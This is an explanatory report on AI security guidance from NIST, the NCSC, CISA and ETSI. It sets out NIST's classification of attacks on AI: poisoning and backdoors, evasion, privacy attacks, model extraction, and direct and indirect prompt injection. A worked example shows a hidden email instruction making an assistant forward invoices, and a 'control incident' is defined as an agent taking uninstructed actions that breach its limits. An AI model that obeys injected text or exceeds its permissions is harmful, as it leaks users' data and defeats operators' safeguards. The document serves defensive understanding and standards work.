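# How national cyber agencies and standards bodies write AI security guidance

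## Who writes AI security guidance, and what force it has

AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their surroundings from attack. It is part of cyber security, and governments have mostly assigned it to existing cyber security bodies. National cyber agencies assess threats and advise or defend the country. Standards bodies publish technical documents that interested parties have agreed on. Since 2023, a few governments have also set up institutes that test AI models. Almost nothing these bodies publish about AI binds private companies by itself. A document gains force when a legislature, a regulator or a large customer relies on it.

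### Cyber agencies, standards bodies and testing institutes

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) both collects signals intelligence and gives cyber security advice.

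These agencies have information that outsiders lack, from organisations that attackers have hit and, in some cases, from intercepted communications. When General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced an AI Security Center in 2023, he listed "leveraging foreign intelligence insights" among its tasks, along with helping with best-practice guidelines, according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. But an agency that learns of an attack through intelligence often cannot publish how it knows, so readers have to take much of its advice on trust.

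ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, by contrast, has no intelligence service to draw on, because EU member states keep intelligence work for themselves. It relies on public sources and on what national authorities share, and it puts much of its effort into advice, certification schemes and help with carrying out EU law.

While the agencies draw authority from secret information, standards bodies draw it from a procedure in which committees write drafts, collect objections, answer them and vote. ISO and IEC do this worldwide, with national standards organisations as members, and CEN and CENELEC do it for Europe. At ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, companies can join directly. The resulting text carries weight because competitors, and sometimes rival countries, have accepted it.

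Consensus standards take years to develop. In a 2026 keynote for the American National Standards Institute, Schlenoff dated the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI to 2017 and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, to December 2023. According to the same slides, there were no consensus standards yet for AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions with software tools to pursue a goal with limited human involvement.

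The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fits this group only loosely. GovInfo's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Publications* describes it as a "non-regulatory" agency of the Commerce Department. Its own staff write most of its AI documents, consulting widely rather than putting them to a vote of members. Before NIST released a preliminary draft on AI and cyber security in December 2025, its staff issued a concept paper in February, ran a workshop in April and held a series of meetings over the summer. More than 6,500 people joined the project's "community of interest", and the public then had 45 days to comment on the draft. A workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 drew over 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the institute's incident response guidelines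 among the work to follow. These participation figures don't show whose comments changed the text, because NIST's staff decide which changes to make.

The testing institutes are the newest of these bodies. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Their strengths are access to models, sometimes before public release, and staff who know how to probe them.

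The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) needs companies' consent for access to their models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in 2025 by converting the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave it the job of making "voluntary agreements" with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

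CAISI is less neutral than a standards committee tries to be. In a March 2026 overview, NIST (2026) said the centre's focus areas include tracking competition with China and protecting US AI from adversaries. The same overview places CAISI beside NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the older unit responsible for NIST's general cyber security guidance. So one US agency contains both a testing institute and something close to a standards body, whereas in Britain AISI, the NCSC and the national standards organisation are separate.

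The bodies also write guidance together. In October 2026, NIST and CISA, working with the NSA's AI centre, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate AI agents (gHale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*).

### From threat assessment to law

The documents these bodies produce differ greatly in how binding they are, though they look alike to an outsider and newspapers tend to call them all "rules".

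| Document | What it contains | Force on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | A cyber agency's judgement of what attackers can do now and will probably do next | None; it contains no instructions |
| Guidance | Official advice, anything from broad principles to detailed steps | None |
| Code of practice | A government's numbered expectations of an industry | Usually none, though companies can pledge to follow it |
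| Technical specification | Precise requirements approved by a standards body's committee | None until a law or contract relies on it |
| Formal standard | Requirements that have passed a recognised body's full procedure, normally including a vote by national members | None for companies until a law or contract relies on it; for a European standard, national bodies must withdraw conflicting standards of their own |
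| Law | Duties enacted by a legislature | Binds everyone within its scope, usually with penalties |

The wording also becomes more precise further down the table. A threat assessment might warn that criminals will find software flaws faster. Guidance might advise a company to fix flaws promptly. A specification has to be definite enough for an auditor to check, so it sets out controls, which are specific technical or organisational safeguards that an organisation can put in place and verify. A standard differs from a specification more in how it is approved than in what it contains. An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification itself, while a full European standard also needs a round of national comment and a vote. One text can pass through several of these stages, as Britain's code of practice for AI security did when ETSI took it up.

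US executive orders don't fit neatly into the ranking, because a president can use one to bind federal agencies but generally not to put new duties on private companies. For example, the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the NSA's director the power to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models", in consultation with CISA's director and other officials. For developers, however, the order sets up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to those models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's cyber security provisions as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing.

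Some cyber agencies can also give orders, but only within government, so they can't bind an ordinary company that runs a chatbot. CISA issues binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and the NSA can do the same for national security systems.

Governments can extend the reach of guidance through contracts. For years the US Department of Defense has used a contract clause that requires suppliers holding sensitive information to implement a NIST publication, SP 800-171. No statute makes a small machine shop follow that document, but the shop must do so if it wants to make aircraft parts for the military and handles such information. The clause also requires larger contractors to pass the requirement down to their subcontractors. Governments can also require their own agencies to follow guidance. A 2017 executive order told US federal agencies to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which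 remained voluntary for everyone else.

AI is starting to go the same way. NIST lists a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. It covers evaluating AI during federal procurement for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal staff. A developer can decline a voluntary test but may then find it hard to sell to the government. How hard depends on whether purchasing officers treat the results as a condition of purchase or as background information, and the memorandum alone doesn't determine which they will do.

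European law gives some standards more formal force. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal, are presumed to comply with the law behind it. The standard is still voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance some other way. Insurers and courts can also indirectly encourage companies to follow well-known guidance by treating it as a measure of reasonable care.

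This ranking is by legal force, and documents with more force generally take longer to produce. An agency can publish a warning within days of a new attack, while a formal standard usually takes years. As a result, the only official documents on a new kind of system are often those with the least force. AI agents, for example, now have official guidance but, according to Schlenoff, no consensus standard.

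### Securing AI, defending with AI, resisting attackers who use AI

Policy papers use the heading "AI and cyber security" for three different problems, which NIST's December 2025 draft calls Secure, Defend and Thwart.

AI security deals with attacks on an organisation's own AI systems. Suppose a shop lets an AI assistant read customers' emails and look up their orders. Someone sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant replies with another customer's address. The shop's passwords and firewalls may have worked properly. On its *Super Intelligence Security Center* web page, the NSA defines AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". It presents this work as an extension of secure software practice that also protects the training data, the software frameworks used in training, the models, their abilities, and the whole process of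 development and operation.

AI can also be used for defence. For example, a hospital's two-person security team cannot read the thousands of alerts its computers generate overnight, so an AI system sorts them and puts the ten most suspicious at the top. The danger is that the team relies too heavily on this ranking and never looks at a real intrusion that the system ranked eleventh.

The third problem is attackers who use AI themselves. For example, a caller might use a synthetic copy of the finance director's voice to ask an accounts clerk for an urgent transfer. The targeted firm may own no AI, so this problem concerns far more organisations than the first, and advice on it often resembles ordinary cyber security advice, such as calling back on a known number, installing updates quickly and keeping backups.

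The distinction affects who should act. A model developer can do a lot about the first problem and something about the third, for instance by making its model refuse to write malicious code. The clerk's employer has no control over the model but can do quite a lot about its own payment procedures. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the NIST draft, said that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three". That is probably right for large organisations, but a small one that builds no AI and buys its security from a supplier will mostly face the third.

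Cyber resilience is the ability to withstand a cyber attack, keep essential services running and recover. A hospital is resilient if doctors can keep treating patients using paper records while technicians restore the computers from clean backups. Resilience is especially relevant to the third problem, because nobody expects to stop every attack and AI can make attacks cheaper to repeat.

The scope of AI security is not fully settled. An AI system can do "the wrong thing", in the NSA's phrase, without being attacked. NIST's report on its May 2026 workshop counts both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as incidents. That makes sense for incident response teams, which won't know at first what kind of failure they have. It also means that two documents on AI incidents may not cover the same events.

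### "Super intelligence" in US documents

The American documents have also become harder to read since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

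The technology is the same, because the order defines SI the way federal law already defines AI (section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code), as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined. This includes a program that scores loan applications. Researchers and AI companies generally use "superintelligence" to mean a still hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and a reader who brings that meaning to a NIST document on "SI systems" will misunderstand it badly.

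Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order cites no consultation other than a poll of Trump's social media followers, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" rather than "superior" intelligence. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition, which only Congress can enact.

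The names changed quickly. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the day after the order, though its menu still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. CAISI became CAISSI, and its mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the Commerce Department's 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

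Recent NIST drafts on AI have numbers beginning "SP 2400", while earlier reports had numbers beginning "NIST AI". One of these drafts is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the November 2026 version of NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems. Its abstract uses the term "SI systems" and its keywords include "artificial intelligence", so a search for either term alone could miss part of the record.

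Other agencies' usage is just as mixed. A State Department cable extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, 2026). In December, Giella found both terms in use on several departments' websites (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). California's governor has ordered the state's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

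Companies face mainly clerical work, at least until Congress acts. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes the practical task as managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. A supplier could receive a federal notice about SI under a contract that mentions only AI, and its lawyers would have to check whether the two terms cover the same product. Wiley Rein sees a similar risk if federal language diverges from international standards and state laws, which still use "AI".

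## NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems

US agencies' vocabulary for attacks on AI has been fairly stable, although their name for the technology has changed. Much of that vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report that describes defences and classifies and names the known attacks on machine learning systems, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The current final edition, AI 100-2 E2025, dates from March 2025. NIST published a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December.

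### From a 2019 draft to an index of attacks on agents

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was NIST's first attempt to classify attacks on AI systems. Elham Tabassi worked at NIST, and the four co-authors worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Their text never got beyond a draft. In March 2023 Oprea and Vassilev replaced it with a new draft, which stayed open for comment for almost seven months. Vassilev, Oprea and two colleagues published the final version in 2024.

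The 2025 edition has six authors. Apostol Vassilev works at NIST and Alina Oprea at Northeastern University. Hamin was at the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and Xander Davies was at Britain's AISI. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson worked for Cisco, which sells AI security products, so industry helped write the text as well as commenting on it. The report creates no legal duty, and following it gives a company no legal defence.

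According to Cisco, the 2025 edition expanded the treatment of generative AI and added an index that gives each attack a number, such as NISTAML.015. NIST's web page for Hamin and colleagues shows that the agency reported an error on the index's first page in June 2025 and left the correction to a later revision. The index also omits two numbers that appear in the body of the report. These errors are small, but they matter if other documents cite attacks by number.

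The November 2026 draft concentrates on AI agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. The 2025 edition gave agents only two paragraphs and described security research on them as "still in its early stages". The draft still sorts attacks by life cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Hamin and four of the previous co-authors wrote it, without Anderson. Fordyce now works for ElevenLabs, a synthetic voice company.

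### The five dimensions

The classification covers only attacks that exploit the way a system learns from data. It leaves ordinary cyber attacks, such as stealing the password to a server that runs an AI model, to older classifications. It also excludes failures that involve no attacker, such as a model that is simply inaccurate.

NIST classifies attacks first by the type of AI system they target. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. NIST then classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle in which they happen, which is either training, while the model is learning, or deployment, when people are using it.

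NIST classifies attackers' goals mostly as traditional cyber security does. An attacker may want to stop other people using the system (availability), make it perform wrongly in a way that suits the attacker (integrity), or obtain restricted information (privacy). For generative AI, NIST adds misuse enablement, which means getting around limits that the system's owner has placed on its use. For example, a person who tricks a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions may not want to damage the chatbot.

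Capabilities are the things an attacker can control, including training data, the model, its source code, the inputs to a deployed model and outside documents that the system will read. NIST calls control over such documents "resource control". Some attackers have only query access, meaning they can send requests and see the answers, as any customer can.

The last dimension is how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Few real attackers have complete knowledge, but testers assume it when they want to measure how well a defence works in the worst case.

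### Poisoning and evasion

In data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the examples a model learns from. Around 2016, for instance, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to distort what its spam filter learned, so that later malicious messages would get through. Poisoning can make a model useless for everyone or change its answers in a few chosen cases. It can also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger. In model poisoning, a related attack, someone tampers with the model itself, perhaps before supplying it to another company.

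Ordinary security measures can control who edits a dataset and confirm that nobody altered a file in transit, but they can't rule out that an example was deliberately misleading to begin with. This is a serious problem for large language models, the models behind chatbots, because their developers collect text from much of the public web and can't vouch for every page. Checking the finished model is also hard, because a buyer may be unable to inspect its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) the way programmers can often inspect source code. Hamin and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later safety training.

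Evasion takes place after training. The attacker controls only the input and alters it so that the model gets it wrong, often in a way that would not fool a person. Researchers have defeated a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Criminals tend to use simpler methods that need no advanced mathematics. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks it ran for US state agencies, including people wearing masks or showing pictures of someone else. Apruzzese and colleagues, cited by Hamin and colleagues, looked at 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 evasion attempts, in which the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

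In such cases there is no faulty line of code to patch, because the software processes a valid input as its programmers intended. The model, however, may rely on features that don't match what people see. Keeping the model secret helps only partly, because an attacker can build a substitute, find an input that fools it and try the same input on the real target. An input that fools one model often fools another, a property researchers call transferability.

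### Privacy attacks and model extraction

Most privacy attacks require only the ability to query the model. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. One simple method is to measure the model's error on the record. Training reduces a model's errors on the examples it has seen, so an unusually small error suggests that the record was among them. Other attacks reconstruct individual records, estimate what share of the people in the data had some trait, or get a generative model to repeat text it has memorised.

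Encryption and access controls protect stored records, but here the information leaks through the model's normal answers. Developers may not be able to prevent all of this leakage by training more carefully. Hamin and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Feldman that a model must memorise some training labels to approach the best possible accuracy.

Model extraction also uses queries, but the attacker wants the model's architecture, its weights or a copy that performs about as well. NIST classifies this as a privacy attack because researchers use "privacy" for any loss of confidential information, including trade secrets. A company that sells access to a model has to answer its customers' queries, and each answer reveals a little about how the model works. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of commercial language models this way. The company can cap the number of queries or look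 for suspicious ones, but a determined attacker with enough money can get round both measures. The attacker can then use what they learn in other attacks, such as evasion.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. The company that builds an application writes a system prompt that describes the model's job. The user's request and any documents the model has looked up follow as more text.

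In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types a prompt meant to override the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in a web page, document or email that the model will read later, and the user is often the victim. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to bypass restrictions on what the model will produce.

Hamin and colleagues compare the underlying flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, because reading text and following instructions are the same process. Firewalls and virus scanners are also of little use, since the hostile content may be an ordinary English sentence in an email.

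### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, apparently from a caterer, contains text she can't see, with instructions to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The assistant has permission to send email, and it forwards them.

| Dimension | Place in the classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Generative AI, working as an agent | The assistant reads text and acts through an email tool |
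| Life cycle stage | Deployment | The attacker had no part in training the model |
| Goal | Privacy compromise | The attacker wants the invoices |
| Capability | Resource control | The attacker controls one message that the assistant will read, but not the model or the manager's request |
| Knowledge | Black-box | The attacker only has to guess that an assistant reads the mail |

In the 2025 index, the technique is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and the result is "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039). A different hidden instruction could change the goal without changing the rest of the table. An instruction to give a false summary would make the attack an integrity violation, and an instruction to perform an endless task would make it an attack on availability. Hamin and colleagues also describe an email that instructs the assistant to send similar emails to all the user's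 contacts, so that the attack spreads like a computer worm.

The caterer's impostor didn't have to break into anything, because anyone can send an email and the assistant already had the permissions it used. Those permissions are the easiest thing to change. If the assistant needed the manager's approval before sending anything outside the company, it might still follow the hidden text, but she would have a chance to stop the invoices from leaving.

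### What the defences cost and where they fail

Hamin and colleagues acknowledge that many defences have held up poorly. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting evasion attempts, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 published defences. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but no such proof exists for the learning algorithms in common use, and developers mostly adopt a defence because it has worked so far.

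Adversarial training is one of the more durable defences against evasion. Developers create misleading inputs, label them correctly and add them to the training data. The model becomes harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training takes more computation. Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common prediction. It can guarantee that small changes won't alter the result, but typically only for some inputs. Formal verification can give mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour, but so far it works poorly on large models.

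Differential privacy gives a rigorous guarantee against some privacy attacks, though its strength depends on a number called ε. In the original definition, a training method M satisfies the guarantee if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of outcomes S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%, so an attacker who sees the outcome learns little about whether that person was in the data. A smaller ε requires more random noise, which makes the model less accurate. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 census release, which means one record could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^ε, or about 330 million. The formula describes the worst case, so the release may still have protected people well, but the formula alone gives very little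 assurance. Hamin and colleagues recommend that developers also measure privacy by attacking their own models. Differential privacy offers no guarantee against model extraction because it protects the training data, not the model.

Developers can defend against prompt injection by training a model to prioritise trusted instructions, marking outside text as untrusted, or having a second model screen inputs and outputs. The second model can also be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the first. Developers can also remove toxic material from the training data, but the model may then be worse at recognising such material. Evaluators test a model at one moment and may miss what an attacker with more time would find. Since no current defence stops every technique, Hamin and colleagues suggest designing systems assuming that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. One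 option is to use several models with different permissions, so that the one that reads strangers' messages can't do much harm.

Resistance to attack trades off against both accuracy and explainability, and privacy trades off against fairness. NIST deliberately doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. This is reasonable, but it means that a hospital or a government buyer won't find a minimum standard in the report.

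Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that part of the problem is permanent. He treats a system's guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests, as a checker that can verify proofs, and adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to it. The argument concerns statements of the form "no program of length n or less outputs prompt x", where x is a forbidden prompt. For any n, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify one such statement for a very large n, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found that x, and output it. But this program would be much shorter than n, which contradicts the statement. So there are truths about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify.

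When the paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2026, NIST presented it as proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, but the published argument doesn't prove that much. A checker that can't compute the shortest program for a prompt may still correctly flag the prompt as harmful, and a system that refuses every request is useless but safe from every adversarial prompt. The long record of broken defences is better evidence that attackers will keep finding ways past guardrails.

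NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Vassilev recommends that organisations employ red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and update the guardrails whenever the teams find a new weakness. He also wants organisations to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. His aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

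### Why policy documents need the definitions

Definitions matter when someone has to write a requirement. Suppose a hospital's contract requires a supplier to test a medical records assistant for "prompt injection". If the supplier takes this to mean only hostile requests typed by users, the assistant could pass the test and still obey hidden text in a referral letter. With NIST's index, the contract could name direct attacks (NISTAML.018) and indirect ones (NISTAML.015) separately. In its announcement of the November draft, NIST (2026) gives "fine-grain referencing" as one purpose of the two indexes.

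Later NIST work draws on the classification. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), a project to adapt the institute's catalogue of safeguards to AI, lists the classification's 2025 edition as its only directly related publication. Designing a safeguard requires knowing the attack it must counter, so if the classification omits an attack, the safeguards could fail to cover it.

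*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, is more loosely connected to NIST's classification. It covers incidents during AI training and evaluation, and its definition of an agent is close to the one in the 2025 glossary. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or safeguards. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act.

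By that definition, the caterer's email would not cause a control incident, because an adversary told the assistant what to do. If the assistant had broken its operator's rules by forwarding the invoices without any hidden instruction, that might have been one. In both cases, the manager would see her invoices going to a stranger. Investigators would have to find the cause to classify the incident, so they would need a copy of everything the assistant had read.

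Some companies don't use NIST's terms, even when their staff helped write them. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes existing guidance as fragmented and offers Cisco's own classification. It also notes that NIST itself says its definitions are not exhaustive. A later version of Cisco's classification, described in *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, merges prompt injection and jailbreaking into one category because researchers would probably disagree about how to sort the hardest cases.

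NIST's definitions make some disagreement over classification likely. Prompt injection is defined by its method and jailbreaking by its purpose, so one message can be both. An engineer building a filter may have little need to distinguish the two. A regulator counting incidents would probably want to count them separately, because a user who talks a chatbot into breaking its rules harms different people than a stranger who hides instructions in someone else's email, and the two cases call for different remedies.

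## From British guidelines to a European standard

NIST's classification describes attacks but leaves each organisation to decide how much protection is enough. British officials wanted a common minimum level of protection that companies in other countries would also accept. Producing it took about two years and four documents, each building on the last.

| Date | Document | Authors | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
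| November 2023 | Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | NCSC and CISA, with other agencies and industry experts | Agencies from 18 countries put their names to it |
| January 2025 | UK code of practice | The British technology ministry, with the NCSC | The government published it on its own authority |
| April 2025 | Technical specification TS 104 223 | ETSI's committee on securing AI, working from the British text | ETSI's members, through the committee |
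| December 2025 | European standard EN 304 223 | The same committee | A vote of national standards organisations |

### The 2023 guidelines

The NCSC and CISA published their guidelines in the same month that Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British ministry that wrote the next document, later reported in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* that the two agencies had developed the text with industry experts and 23 agencies and ministries from around the world. DSIT mentions no objections and no public consultation at this stage.

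The guidelines mostly listed things for AI developers to consider. A developer choosing a model, for instance, could weigh its complexity, the origin of its training data and whether anyone could explain its outputs. A developer assessing threats could consider the worst output the system might produce and its consequences. The advice was sensible, but an auditor would struggle to tell whether a company had followed it. DSIT wanted a code that listed specific actions and named who should take them.

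### What 123 replies changed

DSIT commissioned research before it drafted the code. Mindgard, an AI security company, found 45 different recommendations in 67 publications. A separate risk assessment collected 22 examples of attacks on AI systems. Only a few were real incidents and the rest were demonstrations, so the case for the code rested mainly on evidence of what attackers could do.

The draft had 12 principles and was open for comment from 15 May to 9 August 2024. The NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides, records 12 workshops and 123 responses, including five from governments, ten from trade associations and nine from membership bodies. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) shows that, of the 72 responding organisations that named a home region, 54% had their headquarters in the UK and 26% in North America. Only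 7%, about five organisations, came from the rest of Europe, where the text later became a standard.

Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 11% opposed it and 9% didn't know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures don't measure how much of the industry agreed, because a trade association's reply counted the same as an individual's. techUK (2024), which represents technology companies in Britain, reported that most of the members who contributed to its reply saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to first encourage companies to apply existing standards to AI, and then look for gaps.

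The most common complaint was a lack of detail. Of those who answered, 45% thought the code had enough and 32% thought it didn't. DSIT called the 45% "a majority", though it was less than half, and cited this support as one reason for not adding sub-provisions. Instead, it commissioned a separate implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos. DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each version.

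Other objections changed the code itself. Respondents pointed out that "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law, so DSIT switched to "data custodian". Some wanted the code to cover what happens to a model when its owner retires it or passes it on, and DSIT added a thirteenth principle on this. Others thought the testing provisions were too prescriptive because there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. DSIT stopped recommending red teaming and recommended independent security testers instead. It turned down requests to cover ethics, bias and safety, which it considered outside the code's scope.

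DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is weaker than its draft in places. The draft required developers to validate that public training data would not compromise their security. The final code requires them only to document where the data came from, how they got it and how they used it. That is probably more realistic, and a good record at least helps developers check later whether they used a known batch of poisoned data. The code also changed the ability to restore a system to a known good state from a requirement to a recommendation. That change is harder to understand, and DSIT says only that it was responding to feedback.

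DSIT also made some provisions stricter. It made keeping logs a requirement, along with giving users guidance on a system's limits. A new provision requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Nobody can promise this in the literal sense, given the long list of broken defences in NIST's report. DSIT acknowledges in another provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. An assessor would therefore have to decide how much resistance is enough.

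DSIT published the code on 31 January 2025, together with a formal response that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented to Parliament. Because the code is voluntary, ministers could issue it without a vote in Parliament.

### Two kinds of approval at ETSI

DSIT had already decided to take the code to ETSI, citing industry's key role there, the free access to standards and the usually fast process. Some respondents would have preferred other standards bodies. ETSI's committee on securing AI first met in December 2023. By May 2025 it had issued 16 publications, according to its chair (Cadzow, 2025).

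AI and cyber security experts at ETSI reviewed the British text, and ETSI published the technical specification in April 2025, less than three months after the code came out. ETSI has not said how many comments its experts made or what they objected to.

Committee members sent by companies, ministries and research institutes settle a technical specification among themselves, normally by consensus. National standards organisations don't have to consult anyone about it or adopt it.

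National standards organisations must vote on a European standard. Each one consults people in its own country and then casts a single vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more. A few companies with the time to attend every ETSI meeting could have a lot of influence over a specification, but to get a European standard they would also have to satisfy countries whose experts attended none of those meetings. Small firms and public bodies that don't belong to ETSI can also comment, if they notice the national consultation.

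ETSI put its draft to a combined consultation and vote in September 2025. Slovenia's standards institute, for example, took comments until 30 November. The procedure closed on 8 December, and ETSI adopted the standard the same day. The published text gives these dates but not the comments or the result of the vote, so it doesn't show how much opposition there was.

Adoption required the national organisations to publish the text as a national standard or endorse it, and to withdraw any conflicting national standards, by 30 September 2026. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025 and Slovenia's came out a week later.

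ETSI's specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists 21 outside publications as "necessary" for applying it, while the European standard of the same title lists all of them as background reading. The 21 include a 2022 NIST draft that NIST had since replaced, Cisco's responsible AI framework and a beta version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. On a strict reading of the specification, a start-up would have had to consult its competitors' policies to comply. The standard's list is still somewhat out of date, because it cites the first edition of NIST's classification of attacks instead of the March 2025 one.

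According to the NCSC's slides, one purpose of moving from a specification to a European standard was to align with the EU's AI Act. ETSI's standard and the Act use compatible roles, but Estonia's catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard. As adopted, it isn't a harmonised standard, so a company that follows it isn't presumed to comply with the Act.

### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

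The European standard has 13 principles in five phases. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions, the same number that ETSI (2025) gave for the specification.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Provisions with a "shall" | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1 awareness of threats; 2 design for security; 3 threats and risks; 4 human responsibility | 26 | 18 | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs |
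| Secure development | 5 assets; 6 infrastructure; 7 supply chain; 8 documentation; 9 testing | 31 | 22 | Keep an inventory of models, data and other assets |
| Secure deployment | 10 communication with users and others affected | 5 | 4 | Tell users where and how the organisation will use and store their data |
| Secure maintenance | 11 updates; 12 monitoring | 8 | 3 | Supply security updates where possible |
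| Secure end of life | 13 disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 | Securely delete data and settings when retiring a system |

Many provisions apply ordinary cyber security to AI, such as having a tested incident plan or publishing a way for outsiders to report flaws. Others respond to particular attacks. A developer that sells access to a model might make it harder to copy through repeated queries by limiting how often a customer can use it. Developers also have to release cryptographic hashes of the components they share, to help buyers detect tampering. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The rule on permissions limits the damage from indirect prompt injection.

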